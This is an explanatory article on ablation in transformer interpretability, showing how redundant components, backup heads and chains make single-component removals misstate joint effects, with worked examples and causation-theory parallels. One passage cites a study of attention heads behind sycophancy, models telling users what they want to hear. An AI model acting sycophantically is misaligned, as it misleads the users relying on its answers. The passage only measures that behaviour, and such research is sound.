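# Redundancy in neural networks: why removing one component at a time can understate what a group of them does

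## What an ablation measures

An ablation is an experiment in which a researcher disables one component of a trained neural network, runs the network on the same input as before, and records how the output changes. A component may be an attention head, an MLP layer, a single neuron, or a learned feature, which is a direction in the network's internal activity that a separate model has identified. Ablation is one of the main tools of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour by what its internal parts compute.

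Researchers commonly use the size of the change an ablation causes to measure how much a component matters. This can understate the component's importance when there is redundancy, meaning that other components can wholly or partly replace what it contributes. If several parts of a network can do the same job, disabling any one of them may change very little, even though disabling all of them together destroys the behaviour. To see how this happens, we need to know what an ablation alters inside the network and what the researcher measures afterwards.

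### The running sum inside a transformer

Most experiments on this subject use transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Many use GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each.

A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token and its position. An attention head moves information between positions by assigning weights to the tokens so far and bringing in a weighted mixture of information from them. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer processes each position's vector separately, passing it through a set of neurons. Both kinds of component take the current vector as input and add their output to it rather than replacing it, so the vector at each position is a running sum, called the residual stream. Gould, Ong and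 colleagues (2023) define it in *Successor Heads* as the embeddings plus everything that heads and MLPs have added.

After the last layer, the model rescales the vector at the final position to a standard size, a step called normalisation, and multiplies it by a fixed "unembedding" matrix. The result is one number for every token in the vocabulary. These numbers are the logits, and the higher a token's logit, the more probable it is as the next word. Written out:

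logits = W · norm(e + c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ)

Here e is the initial vector of the last token, each c is what one component adds at that position, and W is the unembedding matrix. Multiplication by W is linear, and normalisation does little more than divide by a single number. As long as that number stays the same, every logit is a sum with one term per component. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) therefore define a component as anything that adds its output to the residual stream, from a whole attention layer to one neuron.

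### The logit difference

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the test case that researchers return to most often, indirect object identification. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right next word is "Mary" and the wrong one is "John". The logit difference is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small has a mean logit difference of 3.56 and gives the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John", but the right name's average probability is only 49% because the model also assigns probability to other words.

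The logit difference suits a network whose components add their outputs to a running sum. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that a component which writes one logit in favour of "Mary" adds 1 to the difference whatever the other components have written, apart from normalisation. By contrast, 2 extra logits can raise the probability of "Mary" by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point. Accuracy is coarser still, because it records only whether "Mary" stays ahead. An ablation that reduces the difference from 3.5 to 0.5 removes most of the preference for "Mary" but has no effect on accuracy. The logit difference can also be ambiguous, since it shrinks whether the logit for "Mary" falls or the logit for "John" rises. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise looking at the two logits separately.

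With this measure, the single effect of a component is the drop in logit difference when a researcher ablates only that component. The joint effect of a group is measured in the same unit. On the same task, *ObserverBench* (2026) scores sets of heads by how many logits the right name loses from its lead when the heads are removed together.

### Three ways to make a component absent

To ablate a component of a transformer, a researcher has to replace the component's output with another vector, because later layers still take a vector as input. The three common replacements reflect different assumptions about what it means for the component to be absent.

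Zero ablation sets a component's output to a vector of zeros and treats this as removing the component. But the component may never have output zeros during training. Its output may have had a steady average, and Wang and colleagues note that later parts of the network may rely on that average as a constant. They found the results of zero ablation noisy in practice. According to *Circuit Breaking* (2023), a zero can even be so unusual at some point in the network that it acts as a strong signal. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) used zero ablation but repeated its main experiments with mean ablation, because nothing guarantees that zero is a neutral value.

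Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a reference set of prompts. The component still contributes this constant, but its output no longer depends on the current prompt. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that averaging removes the information that varies across the reference set and preserves whatever is constant, so the result depends on which prompts are in the set. In the task Wang and colleagues studied, every prompt repeats one name. Averaging over those prompts would have preserved the fact of the repetition, which helps with the task, so they averaged over prompts with three unrelated names instead. They did this separately for each sentence template to keep the grammatical information. Under this ablation, a head that only signals "a name comes next" will appear to have no effect, since it sends the same signal on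 every reference prompt.

Resample ablation replaces a component's output with its output on another prompt. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, consider this probably the most principled option, because every replacement is a pattern of activity that the network really produces. The results are noisy, however, so they averaged the effects of patches from 15 other prompts. A resampled output can also carry false information. If a head adds 1 logit in favour of "Mary" over "John", zeroing it reduces Mary's lead by 1. Replacing its output with one from a prompt in which John receives the drink, where the head adds 1 logit in favour of "John", reduces Mary's lead by 2.

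Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call these two parts of the damage deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of the component's information about the input, and spoofing is the harm the replacement value does by misleading or disrupting later computation. To keep spoofing low, they searched for the constant replacement that does the least harm. They tested it on the indirect object task, measuring loss against the intact model's own predictions. For the median head or MLP layer, the best constant produced 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 17.7% of the loss under resample ablation and 33.0% of the loss under mean ablation. So for a typical component, most of the damage measured by the standard methods came from the replacement value. The choice of method also changes how components rank in importance. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking with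 the ranking from a hand-designed ablation, which swaps in the component's output on a matching prompt with different names. The rank correlation was 0.59 for zero ablation, 0.83 for mean and resample ablation, and 0.91 for the best constant.

So a large effect from ablating one component may reflect the replacement more than the component, and a second kind of ablation is a sensible check. A small effect raises a different problem, which involves the rest of the network.

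### Direct and total effect

When a researcher ablates a component, that component's term in the final sum disappears. Later components also receive a changed input, so their terms may change too. McGrath and colleagues separate these two changes with definitions from causal theory. The direct effect is the change in output when the component takes its new value and everything else keeps its value from the intact run. The total effect is the change in output when all later components recompute.

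In a made-up network with a logit difference of 3.5, head H contributes 1.0, a later head L contributes 0.8, and everything else contributes 1.7. A researcher sets H's output to zero, and we assume for simplicity that the normalising factor stays fixed.

| Condition | H | L | Everything else | Logit difference | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 3.5 | – |
| H ablated, L keeps its old output | 0 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
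| H ablated, L recomputes and depends on H | 0 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| H ablated, L recomputes and compensates | 0 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 3.2 | 0.3 |

The direct effect of H is 1.0 throughout. Its total effect is 1.6 if L depends on H's output, and 0.3 if L contributes more once H is removed. An ordinary ablation measures the total effect, so single effects are total effects. A researcher can calculate the direct effect without ablating anything, by multiplying H's output by the unembedding matrix and using the normalising factor from the intact run. A component can have a total effect without a direct one. For example, a head that acts at the second "John" in the prompt has a direct effect of zero on the next word, because the logits come from the final position and its contribution has to pass through a later head.

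McGrath and colleagues tested a language model with 7 billion parameters on factual statements and found that the total effect of an ablation was smaller than the direct effect for most prompts and layers. One would expect it to be at least as large, since an ablation removes the component's own term and may also break later components, but later layers changed their output in ways that offset the loss. Rushing and Nanda showed that normalisation can also offset part of the loss.

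Contribution and necessity are therefore separate properties. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) notes that a component can contribute a lot without being necessary. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) measured both in a model with GPT-2 small's design, counting single neurons and attention-head channels as components. Fifty-three components carry 90% of a prediction, while removing thirteen is enough to change it.

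### From a small effect to a small role

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026), a review of the method, describes the usual reasoning. Researchers remove a head, measure the change in performance, and infer how necessary the head is. If the change is small, they infer that the head matters little.

A single ablation compares the full network with the network missing only component X, so it shows whether the network needs X while everything else is intact. It doesn't show what X does once another component, Y, has been ablated. Measuring that requires comparing the network with Y ablated to the network with both ablated. The single ablation would be enough if removing one component had the same effect whether or not another was present. Kadem and Zheng identify this assumption and say it frequently fails in neural networks.

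Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, studied pairs of components in which the first feeds the second, using interventions that replace one output at a time. They proved that if the connection between the two is a straight-line function, one can add an interaction term to any candidate explanation without changing its predictions for these interventions. The data then cannot show whether the interaction exists. The interaction may still be negligible. For one connected pair of heads in GPT-2 small, on the indirect object task, they used joint interventions to run the two missing conditions and found that a change in the earlier head altered the later head's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run. They treat that result as exploratory.

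Elsewhere in the same model, the effects of ablating components one at a time are a poor guide to the effect of ablating them together. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small still did the task well when they ablated any single MLP layer except the first, but could no longer do it when they ablated all eleven later MLP layers together. The joint failure could mean that these layers compensate for one another, or only that the network breaks down when so much of it is ablated, since eleven MLP layers are a large part of a twelve-layer model.

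The smallest case in which the inference fails has two components, A and B, that can each do a job alone. Heimersheim and Nanda describe it as an OR gate. Suppose that A and B both mark "Mary" as the name to output, and that a later component adds 3 logits in favour of "Mary" whenever it receives at least one mark. With A and B intact, the logit difference is 3. Ablating only A leaves it at 3 because B's mark remains, and ablating only B leaves it at 3 because A's mark remains. Both single effects are zero, the same as for a component that does nothing. Ablating A and B together reduces the logit difference to 0.

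## Why the effects of single removals need not add up

In the OR example, each of the two components has a single effect of zero, but their joint effect is 3 logits. Single effects can also add up to more than the joint effect. To analyse both cases, let the damage v(S) be the drop in the logit difference when a researcher ablates every component in the set S and lets the rest of the network recompute. Ablating nothing does no damage, so v(∅) = 0. The single effect of A is v(A), and the joint effect of A and B is v(A, B).

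### Additive, OR and AND cases

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) sort connections by how a later component combines its inputs. In an ADDER gate, the inputs make separate contributions that add up. In an OR gate, the later component needs only one of its inputs, while in an AND gate it needs all of them. The table shows the logit difference in three made-up networks, one for each type of gate, where the preference for the right answer depends entirely on components A and B.

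| Condition | Additive | OR | AND |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B intact | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Only A ablated | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Only B ablated | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| A and B ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Subtracting each row from the first gives the damage:

| Quantity | Additive | OR | AND |
|---|---|---|---|
| v(A) | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| v(B) | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| v(A) + v(B) | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| v(A, B) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Conditional effect of B after ablating A | 1 | 2 | 0 |
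| Interaction | 0 | +2 | −2 |

The joint effect is 2 in every network, while the summed single effects are 2, 0 and 4. The interaction is the gap between them:

I(A, B) = v(A, B) − v(A) − v(B)

The interaction also equals the conditional effect of B after ablating A, which is v(A, B) − v(A), minus the single effect of B. If the interaction is positive, each component matters more once the other is absent, and the joint effect is superadditive, meaning it is greater than the sum of the single effects. If the interaction is negative, each component matters less once the other is absent, and the joint effect is subadditive, or less than that sum.

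Heimersheim and Nanda connect OR structures with parallel components, such as backup heads, and AND structures with components in series, where a later head depends on an earlier one. Chen and colleagues searched language models for the three gates and found that OR gates typically join backup paths for the same function, while AND gates often join paths that supply different things the model needs.

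Real components rarely replace each other completely. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measured a case of partial redundancy in GPT-2 small. Their prompts have the form "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", so a sensible ending is a number above 32. They scored the model by the average logit of the endings above the starting year minus the average logit of the others. Numbering layers from 0, ablating MLP 1 lowered the score by 0.374 and ablating MLP 2 lowered it by 0.517, a total of 0.891. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than that total, and this difference is the interaction between them. MLP 2 thus contributes 0.517 in the intact network and 0.733 once MLP 1 is ablated.

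### Larger sets

With three or more components, the pairwise interactions may still leave part of the joint effect unexplained. The general solution gives every set T its own term, I(T), which is the part of T's joint effect that remains after subtracting the terms of all smaller sets inside it. For one component the term is the single effect, and for two it is the pairwise interaction. For three it is:

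I(A, B, C) = v(A, B, C) − v(A, B) − v(A, C) − v(B, C) + v(A) + v(B) + v(C)

Writing |T| for the number of components in T, the rule for any size is:

I(T) = sum over all R ⊆ T of (−1)^(|T| − |R|) · v(R)

v(S) = sum over all nonempty T ⊆ S of I(T)

The second line recovers the joint effect from the terms, a step known as Möbius inversion. Gong, Lu and colleagues (*Conditional Co-Ablation*, 2026) and Vaidyanathan and colleagues both apply it to ablation. We can prove the second line by substituting the first into it and counting how often each v(R) occurs. If R has k fewer components than S, v(R) occurs once for every set between R and S, with alternating signs. The signs sum to (1 − 1)^k, which is zero unless R is S itself. The decomposition is therefore exact for any network.

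Three more made-up networks show what can happen beyond pairs. Each has three components and a logit difference of 2.

| Quantity | Any one component is enough | Any two are enough | All three are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage from ablating one | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Damage from ablating two | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Damage from ablating all three | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Interaction of each pair | 0 | +2 | −2 |
| Third-order term | +2 | −4 | +2 |

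When any one of three components is enough, ablating any single component or pair causes no damage. All pairwise interactions are zero, and the entire joint effect is in the third-order term. When any two are enough, a prediction from single effects and pairwise interactions overestimates the damage from removing all three. The pairwise interactions sum to 6, which makes the prediction three times the real damage.

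The sign of a third-order term is also hard to interpret. The term is +2 both when any one of the three components is enough and when all three are needed. Ablating A and B first distinguishes these cases, because it raises the effect of ablating C from 0 to 2 in the first case and lowers it from 2 to 0 in the second. Gong and colleagues prove that this change equals the sum of all interaction terms linking C to the components already ablated. The sum is 0 + 0 + 2 = 2 in the first case and −2 − 2 + 2 = −2 in the second.

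The effect of ablating a component can depend on which others have already been ablated. Suppose a network has three components, A, B and C, and any two are enough to produce a behaviour. Ablating C from the intact network has no effect, because A and B remain. Ablating C after both A and B also has no effect, because the behaviour has already failed. C's role as a backup shows only when either A or B alone has been ablated, since ablating C then stops the behaviour.

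### Why testing every set is impossible

A network with n components has 2ⁿ − 1 nonempty sets of components, each with its own term, so ten components give 1,023 terms. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples and about 2 × 10⁴³ sets in all. Even the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues assigned to the indirect object task form about 67 million sets, and a researcher would have to test each one on many prompts.

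Learned features are even more numerous. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, studied Geneformer, a transformer trained on records of gene activity in about 100 million cells. Ablating 4,065 features in one layer, one at a time, took 17.7 hours on a single graphics processor. At that speed, ablating every pair in the layer would take about four years, and every triple more than 5,000 years.

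Researchers therefore have to choose which sets to test. Testing each component alone and every pair still leaves out almost all of the possible sets, and it can miss the effects of removing larger ones. In the example where any one of three components is enough, removing one or two has no effect, but removing all three does.

### Curvature as the source of interaction

Whether two components interact depends on what the rest of the network does with their outputs. Suppose A and B each add 1 to a running sum x. The sum is 2 in the intact network, 1 after ablating either component and 0 after ablating both. A later component converts x into the logit difference f(x). Three choices of f reproduce the three two-component networks:

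| Later computation | f(2) | f(1) | f(0) | Case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) = x | 2 | 1 | 0 | Additive |
| f(x) = 2 · min(x, 1) | 2 | 2 | 0 | OR |
| f(x) = 2 · max(x − 1, 0) | 2 | 0 | 0 | AND |

A and B do the same thing in all three cases. In the OR case, f levels off once x reaches 1, so the second contribution adds nothing. In the AND case, f stays at zero until x passes 1, so one contribution alone has no effect. The interaction is 2f(1) − f(2) − f(0), which measures how far f deviates from a straight line between 0 and 2. Transformers contain such nonlinearities in their neurons' activation functions, the softmax that sets attention weights, and normalisation.

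Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove a general version for one component and its "bypass", meaning everything that reaches later layers without passing through that component. They compare an original prompt with an altered one. If δ_M is the resulting change in the component's output and δ_B the change in the bypass, the interaction between the two is:

INT = δ_Mᵀ · H̄ · δ_B

H̄ is a matrix of second derivatives, which describe how the slope of the output measure changes as the residual stream changes. These derivatives are averaged over the region between the four possible runs, one for each combination of original or altered values for the component and the bypass. The size of the interaction is at most the length of δ_M times the length of δ_B times the greatest curvature in that region.

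In the formula, the interaction is zero if either change is zero. It is also zero if the later computation is affine in that region, meaning a constant plus a weighted sum of its inputs. Even a curved computation produces no interaction if it is separable, meaning a function of the component's change plus a function of the bypass's change. For example, the computation is separable if two components feed different neurons and the neurons' outputs are only added together.

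The same algebra applies to two heads in one layer. Because v measures damage rather than output, the sign is reversed, and I(A, B) = −δ_Aᵀ · H̄ · δ_B, where each δ is now the change caused by ablating that head.

If the components are in different layers, ablating the earlier one also changes the input to the later one. Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, analyzes two layers by introducing both ablations gradually. The interaction is then an integral of the mixed second derivative, which measures how the effect of one ablation changes as the other gets stronger. Khemais derives a bound for a single attention step but leaves open how to combine such bounds over many layers. On the indirect object task in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, the interaction was measurable in three of five test cases.

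The theory predicts less interaction when the altered prompt is close to the original. To test this, Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured each head's effect in GPT-2 small twice, once with the rest of the model running on the original prompt and once with it running on the altered prompt. Without interaction, the two measurements would agree. On a subject–verb agreement task, where the prompts differ in one word, the two rankings of heads had a correlation of 0.996. On the indirect object task with all names replaced, the correlation was 0.509, and in the larger GPT-2 medium it was 0.15. The choice of ablation therefore matters, because a replacement far from the original output allows more interaction.

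They also examined 129 small transformers that other researchers had compiled from hand-written programs to benchmark interpretability methods. In 99 of them, the interaction was nearly zero for every component and input pair. The compiler stores each variable in its own part of the residual stream, and most operations read variables whose effects add. A method can therefore do well on such a benchmark without being tested on the interactions present in trained language models.

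The link between curvature and joint removal is much older than transformers. Researchers who prune networks, deleting weights to make them smaller, have long approximated the loss around a trained network by a quadratic function. As Yu, Serra and colleagues (2022), in *The Combinatorial Brain Surgeon*, explain, the cost of deleting weights w₁ and w₂ is then:

½H₁₁w₁² + ½H₂₂w₂² + H₁₂w₁w₂

where H holds the second derivatives of the loss. The first two parts are the costs of deleting each weight alone, and the last is their interaction. Optimal Brain Damage, a pruning method from 1989, sets all interactions to zero to keep the calculation manageable. Yu and colleagues instead search for sets of weights whose removals offset one another, and their selection method outperformed others when they deleted a large share of the weights.

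### When single effects overstate the joint effect

Negative interactions are most common where components form a chain. Suppose A detects which name occurs twice in the prompt, and B uses this to favour the other name. Ablating A removes B's input, and ablating B leaves A's output unused. Either ablation reduces performance by 2 logits, and so does ablating both. The single effects sum to 4 because they count the same 2 logits twice. In a chain of ten such components, they would sum to 20, while the joint effect would still be 2. This gap would not be evidence of spare capacity, because none of the ten could replace another.

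The year task includes both signs within a few layers. Earlier researchers had described its first four MLP layers as a chain in which each layer relies on those before it, except that MLP 2 does not rely on MLP 1. A pure chain would produce only negative interactions. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured these values:

| Pair | Mean ablation | Resample ablation |
|---|---|---|
| MLP 0 and MLP 1 | −0.286 | −0.282 |
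| MLP 0 and MLP 2 | −0.391 | −0.429 |
| MLP 0 and MLP 3 | −0.361 | −0.394 |
| MLP 1 and MLP 2 | +0.216 | +0.194 |
| MLP 1 and MLP 3 | −0.039 | −0.057 |
| MLP 2 and MLP 3 | +0.134 | +0.087 |

All three pairs with MLP 0 fit the chain, and so does the weak interaction between MLP 1 and MLP 3. MLP 2 doesn't fit, because it partly compensates for both MLP 1 and MLP 3. The signs are the same under both ablation methods, so they are unlikely to come from one particular replacement value.

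The pair of MLP 2 and MLP 3 also shows that an interaction is a net figure. If MLP 3 relies on MLP 2, some of the damage from removing each layer overlaps, but the interaction is positive because replacement has a larger effect than the overlap. A value near zero, as for MLP 1 and MLP 3, could likewise mean that the layers barely interact or that two opposite effects nearly cancel.

Attention heads that work in series also show negative interactions, as the indirect object circuit will illustrate. The effects of whole groups of heads can also overlap. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) compared five induction heads, which attend to whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, with the larger community of heads they belong to. In four models, the effect of the five heads plus the effect of the rest of the community was much larger than the effect of the whole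 community.

Damage can also be subadditive when components cancel each other rather than form a chain. Suppose two weights multiply the same input, one by 1 and the other by −1, so they cancel. If the input is 1 and the loss is the squared error in the output, deleting either weight raises the loss by 1, while deleting both leaves it unchanged. Each single deletion does harm because it leaves the other weight unopposed. Something similar can happen on a large scale. In Vaidyanathan and colleagues' experiments, ablating all 144 heads of GPT-2 small did less damage on the indirect object task than ablating only the 26 heads of the circuit.

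### Two opposite uses of "redundancy"

Backup components are called redundant because one can replace another, so removing them together does more damage than the sum of removing each alone (superadditive damage). Some researchers use the same word for subadditive damage, where a second ablation adds little because it mostly repeats the damage done by the first.

Kendiukhov uses the second meaning in a study of Geneformer. The study's redundancy ratio is the joint effect of features associated with the same biological pathway, divided by the sum of their single effects. The median for 20 pairs was 0.74. Kendiukhov then ablated eight triplets in all seven combinations, using 200 cells for each triplet, and measured the changes in features of the model's last layer. The average ratio was 0.59 for the seven triplets whose features shared a pathway. Across all eight, 4,703 of 5,000 measured effects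 were subadditive and 7 were superadditive. Kendiukhov concludes that redundancy increases with the number of features.

Backup features would push the ratio above 1, so these results are not evidence that the features can replace one another. The features may plausibly form a chain instead, because each triplet combines features from layers 0, 5 and 11. In a companion study, *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026), ablating a DNA-damage feature in layer 0 strongly reduced a related feature in layer 5, and ablating the layer 5 feature reduced a cell-division feature in layer 17. About 80% of the significant effects in Geneformer were reductions of this kind. In that study, Kendiukhov interprets them as a sign that features carry necessary rather than redundant information.

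The ratio can also fall below 1 without any overlap, because its denominator adds the sizes of the single effects and ignores their signs. For example, one ablation might raise a downstream feature by 2 units and another might lower it by 1. If these effects add exactly, ablating both components raises the feature by 1 unit. The denominator is 3, so the ratio is one third.

The unit of measurement can also make a combined effect smaller than the sum of the single effects. Kendiukhov expresses each effect as Cohen's d, the average change divided by a standard deviation. The companion study's procedure suggests that this is the standard deviation of the change itself. Suppose two ablations each cause an average change of 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and the two changes vary independently across cells. If the changes add exactly, the two ablations together cause an average change of 2 with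 a standard deviation of about 1.41. The combined d is then 1.41, while the separate d values sum to 2, which gives a ratio of 0.71. For three such ablations, the ratio is 0.58. The reported ratios of 0.74 and 0.59 are so close to these values that they cannot establish overlap on their own.

Researchers also label superadditive results inconsistently. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) studies sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear. The joint effect of ten heads was 0.963 times the sum of their individual effects for one kind of sycophancy and 1.27 to 1.48 times the sum for two others. The paper attributes the ratios above 1 to dependencies between heads, but heads that depend on one another in a chain would give a ratio below 1.

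The excess may come from replacement, but it may also come from the measure. The study uses KL divergence, which compares the model's predicted probabilities before and after an ablation. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change in the logits. If two heads shift the logits equally in the same direction, removing both therefore has four times the effect of removing either one. The ratio of the joint effect to the sum of the single effects is 2, even though the changes in the logits add exactly.

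Definitions of interaction also differ in sign, sometimes within one paper. Vaidyanathan and colleagues use INT for the interaction between a component and the rest of the network and xINT for the interaction between ablated components, and the two have opposite signs.

| Quantity | Components that replace each other | Components in a chain |
|---|---|---|
| I(A, B), or xINT in Vaidyanathan and colleagues | Positive | Negative |
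| INT, if one of the two stands for the rest of the network | Negative | Positive |
| Joint effect divided by summed single effects | Above 1 | Below 1 |
| Label in Kendiukhov | Synergy | Redundancy |

The ratio is also less useful for finding backups because it is undefined in a perfect OR case, where both single effects are zero. The interaction in that case still equals the whole joint effect.

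## Kinds of redundancy: overdetermination, preemption and duplicated information

A positive interaction between two components does not show whether both were producing the behaviour at once in the intact network, or one was producing it while the other stayed idle. Philosophers of causation have long argued about these two situations, and Mueller (2024) applied their work to neural networks in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*.

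### Mueller's argument

In practice, researchers call a method causal if it changes something inside a network and observes what happens to the output. Mueller points out that this assumes a counterfactual theory of causation, in which a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened. David Hume gave an early version of the theory in 1748, and the philosopher David Lewis developed the modern one in 1973. Lawyers know it as the but-for test. Researchers apply this test when they ablate a single component, for example to see whether the model would still prefer "Mary" without a particular head.

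The test fails when an effect has several causes and each is sufficient alone. Removing any one of them changes nothing, so the effect seems to have no cause. Mueller argues that this could happen in many places in a neural network. The neurons of an MLP layer all act on later components at the same time, and some probably have similar effects. Earlier studies found redundancy in trained networks even for abstract tasks such as making a verb agree with its subject. Engineers can also prune a network, or train a smaller one to imitate it, without losing much performance. Mueller concludes that searches which ablate one component at a time systematically miss causes, and that nobody knows how many or what kind.

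The step about near-duplicates is the weakest in the argument. Pruning shows that many parts are dispensable, but some of them may do nothing rather than duplicate other parts. The argument holds only if there are parts that are each sufficient for the same effect on the same input. Mueller describes how this could happen with two neurons that feed a later component whose response levels off, as in the OR case.

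The two neurons can have different roles. One might respond to geographical terms and the other to political terms, and both might drive the prediction of a country's name. They would look interchangeable unless the set of questions was wide enough to distinguish them, which is one reason Mueller recommends varied prompts.

### Two stones and one bottle

Suzy and Billy each throw a stone at a bottle with perfect aim, and either stone alone would break it. If the stones hit at the same moment, the breaking is overdetermined. If Suzy's stone arrives first and breaks the bottle before Billy's can reach it, this is preemption. People readily judge in that case that Suzy broke the bottle and Billy did not. Lewis thought that overdetermination produced no such clear judgement.

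Removing one throw at a time gives the same result in both cases. Without Suzy's throw, Billy's stone breaks the bottle, and without Billy's throw, Suzy's does. In preemption, a single ablation reveals the cause that acts first when the one in reserve makes up only part of the loss, as with the backup heads that Mueller gives as an example of preemption in a language model. Mueller writes more generally that a simple ablation would reveal the first cause and miss only the one in reserve, but removing Suzy's throw doesn't reveal its effect, because the bottle still breaks.

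Two made-up networks show which experiments can distinguish overdetermination from preemption. Both have a logit difference of 3. The overdetermined network is the earlier OR example, in which a mark from either A or B is enough. In the preemption network, A adds 3 logits, and B adds 3 only when A's output is missing.

| Experiment | Drop under overdetermination | Drop under preemption |
|---|---|---|
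| Ablate A alone | 0 | 0 |
| Ablate B alone | 0 | 0 |
| Ablate A and hold B at its output from the intact run | 0 | 3 |
| Ablate B and hold A at its output from the intact run | 0 | 0 |
| Ablate A after ablating B | 3 | 3 |
| Ablate B after ablating A | 3 | 3 |
| Ablate A and B together | 3 | 3 |

The two networks have the same single, conditional and joint effects, and the same interaction of +3. A researcher can tell them apart by ablating A while holding B at its old output, or by recording B's output when A is ablated. B's output stays the same under overdetermination but rises from zero under preemption.

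Halpern (2015) points out in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* that a model with variables only for the two throws and the state of the bottle treats Suzy and Billy alike. To represent the difference, the model also needs variables for whether each stone hits.

### Causes under altered circumstances

Lewis himself tried to solve this by looking for a chain of dependence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) shows this working for two assassins, where the second holds fire on seeing the first pull the trigger. The victim's death does not depend on the first assassin taking aim, since the second would have fired instead. But it does depend on the bullet in flight, because the second assassin has stood down by then, and the bullet depends on the first assassin's aim. This approach fails for the stones because Billy's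 stone is already on its way while Suzy's is in mid-air, so the breaking never depends on Suzy's.

In 1965, J. L. Mackie instead described a cause as a necessary part of a set of conditions that are sufficient together. Legal theorists use a similar rule, the NESS test, under which a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set (Dyrkolbotn, 2017, *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*). If both stones hit, one sufficient set contains Suzy's throw and a bottle in its path, but not Billy's throw. Suzy's throw is necessary within that set, even though Billy's stone would have broken the bottle without it. Leaving Billy's throw out of the set amounts to asking what Suzy's throw would have done without his.

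In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl (2008) represent a situation as variables linked by equations, and their definition of causation allows an effect to depend on its cause only "under certain contingencies". In one of their examples, two arsonists drop lit matches in a forest, and either match is enough to burn it down. If one match is set to unlit, contrary to fact, the fire depends on the other. The equivalent in a network is to measure the effect of ablating component A when component B has already been ablated.

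The definition would accept too many causes if it allowed every contingency. If Suzy doesn't throw, whether the bottle shatters depends on Billy's throw, so his throw would count as a cause even when his stone never touched the bottle. Halpern and Pearl add a condition that excludes his throw. Halpern later replaced that condition with a simpler rule that other variables may be held fixed only at their actual values.

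In the preemption case, Billy's stone missed, so we freeze it as missing and remove Suzy's throw. The bottle survives, which makes Suzy's throw a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because removing it never saves the bottle, whichever other facts we freeze. In the overdetermination case, both stones hit, so if we freeze Billy's stone as hitting and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle still breaks. Neither throw is a cause alone, but the two together are, and each is part of that cause.

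Each of these repairs amounts to ablating in a particular context. Halpern and Pearl's contingency corresponds to a conditional effect. Halpern's freezing corresponds to ablating one component while holding another at its intact output. A cause with two parts corresponds to a joint effect. The formal work also shows why the context must be chosen carefully.

In one of Halpern's examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a cup of coffee that nobody has poisoned. The older definitions count the antidote as a cause of the drinker's survival, because it would have mattered if there had been poison. Similarly, a head that has a large effect after a researcher has ablated ten others is able to influence the output, but it may contribute nothing on ordinary inputs when no heads are ablated.

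Andreas and Guenther (2022) object more generally that the strategy counterfactual theories use to handle overdetermination and preemption gives wrong answers about switches. Suppose an engineer sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left, and the tracks rejoin before the station. The train arrives either way, but under the older definitions the switch is a cause of its arrival, because the switch would determine whether the train arrived if the left-hand track were blocked. Similarly, a network component that only selects between two equally good paths could look like a cause of the answer once a researcher has ablated one of the paths.

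The replacement value can also matter. In Dyrkolbotn's main example, Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison and Julie gives him a full one. If we set Julie's dose to zero, Bob survives whether or not Jane gives hers, but if we set it to half, he dies only if Jane adds her half. Halpern's definition therefore counts Jane as part of the cause if half a dose was Julie's only alternative, but not if Julie could have given none. Dyrkolbotn objects that Jane's role should not depend on options Julie never took. In an ablation study, A can likewise have no conditional effect after a researcher zeroes B, but a large one after a milder replacement.

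### How often shared causes stay hidden

Mueller argues that if a researcher accepts missing a few causes so that a search can finish, the missed causes are unlikely to be random. Networks may encode some kinds of phenomena more redundantly than others, in which case a search that misses redundant causes gives a biased picture of what networks compute.

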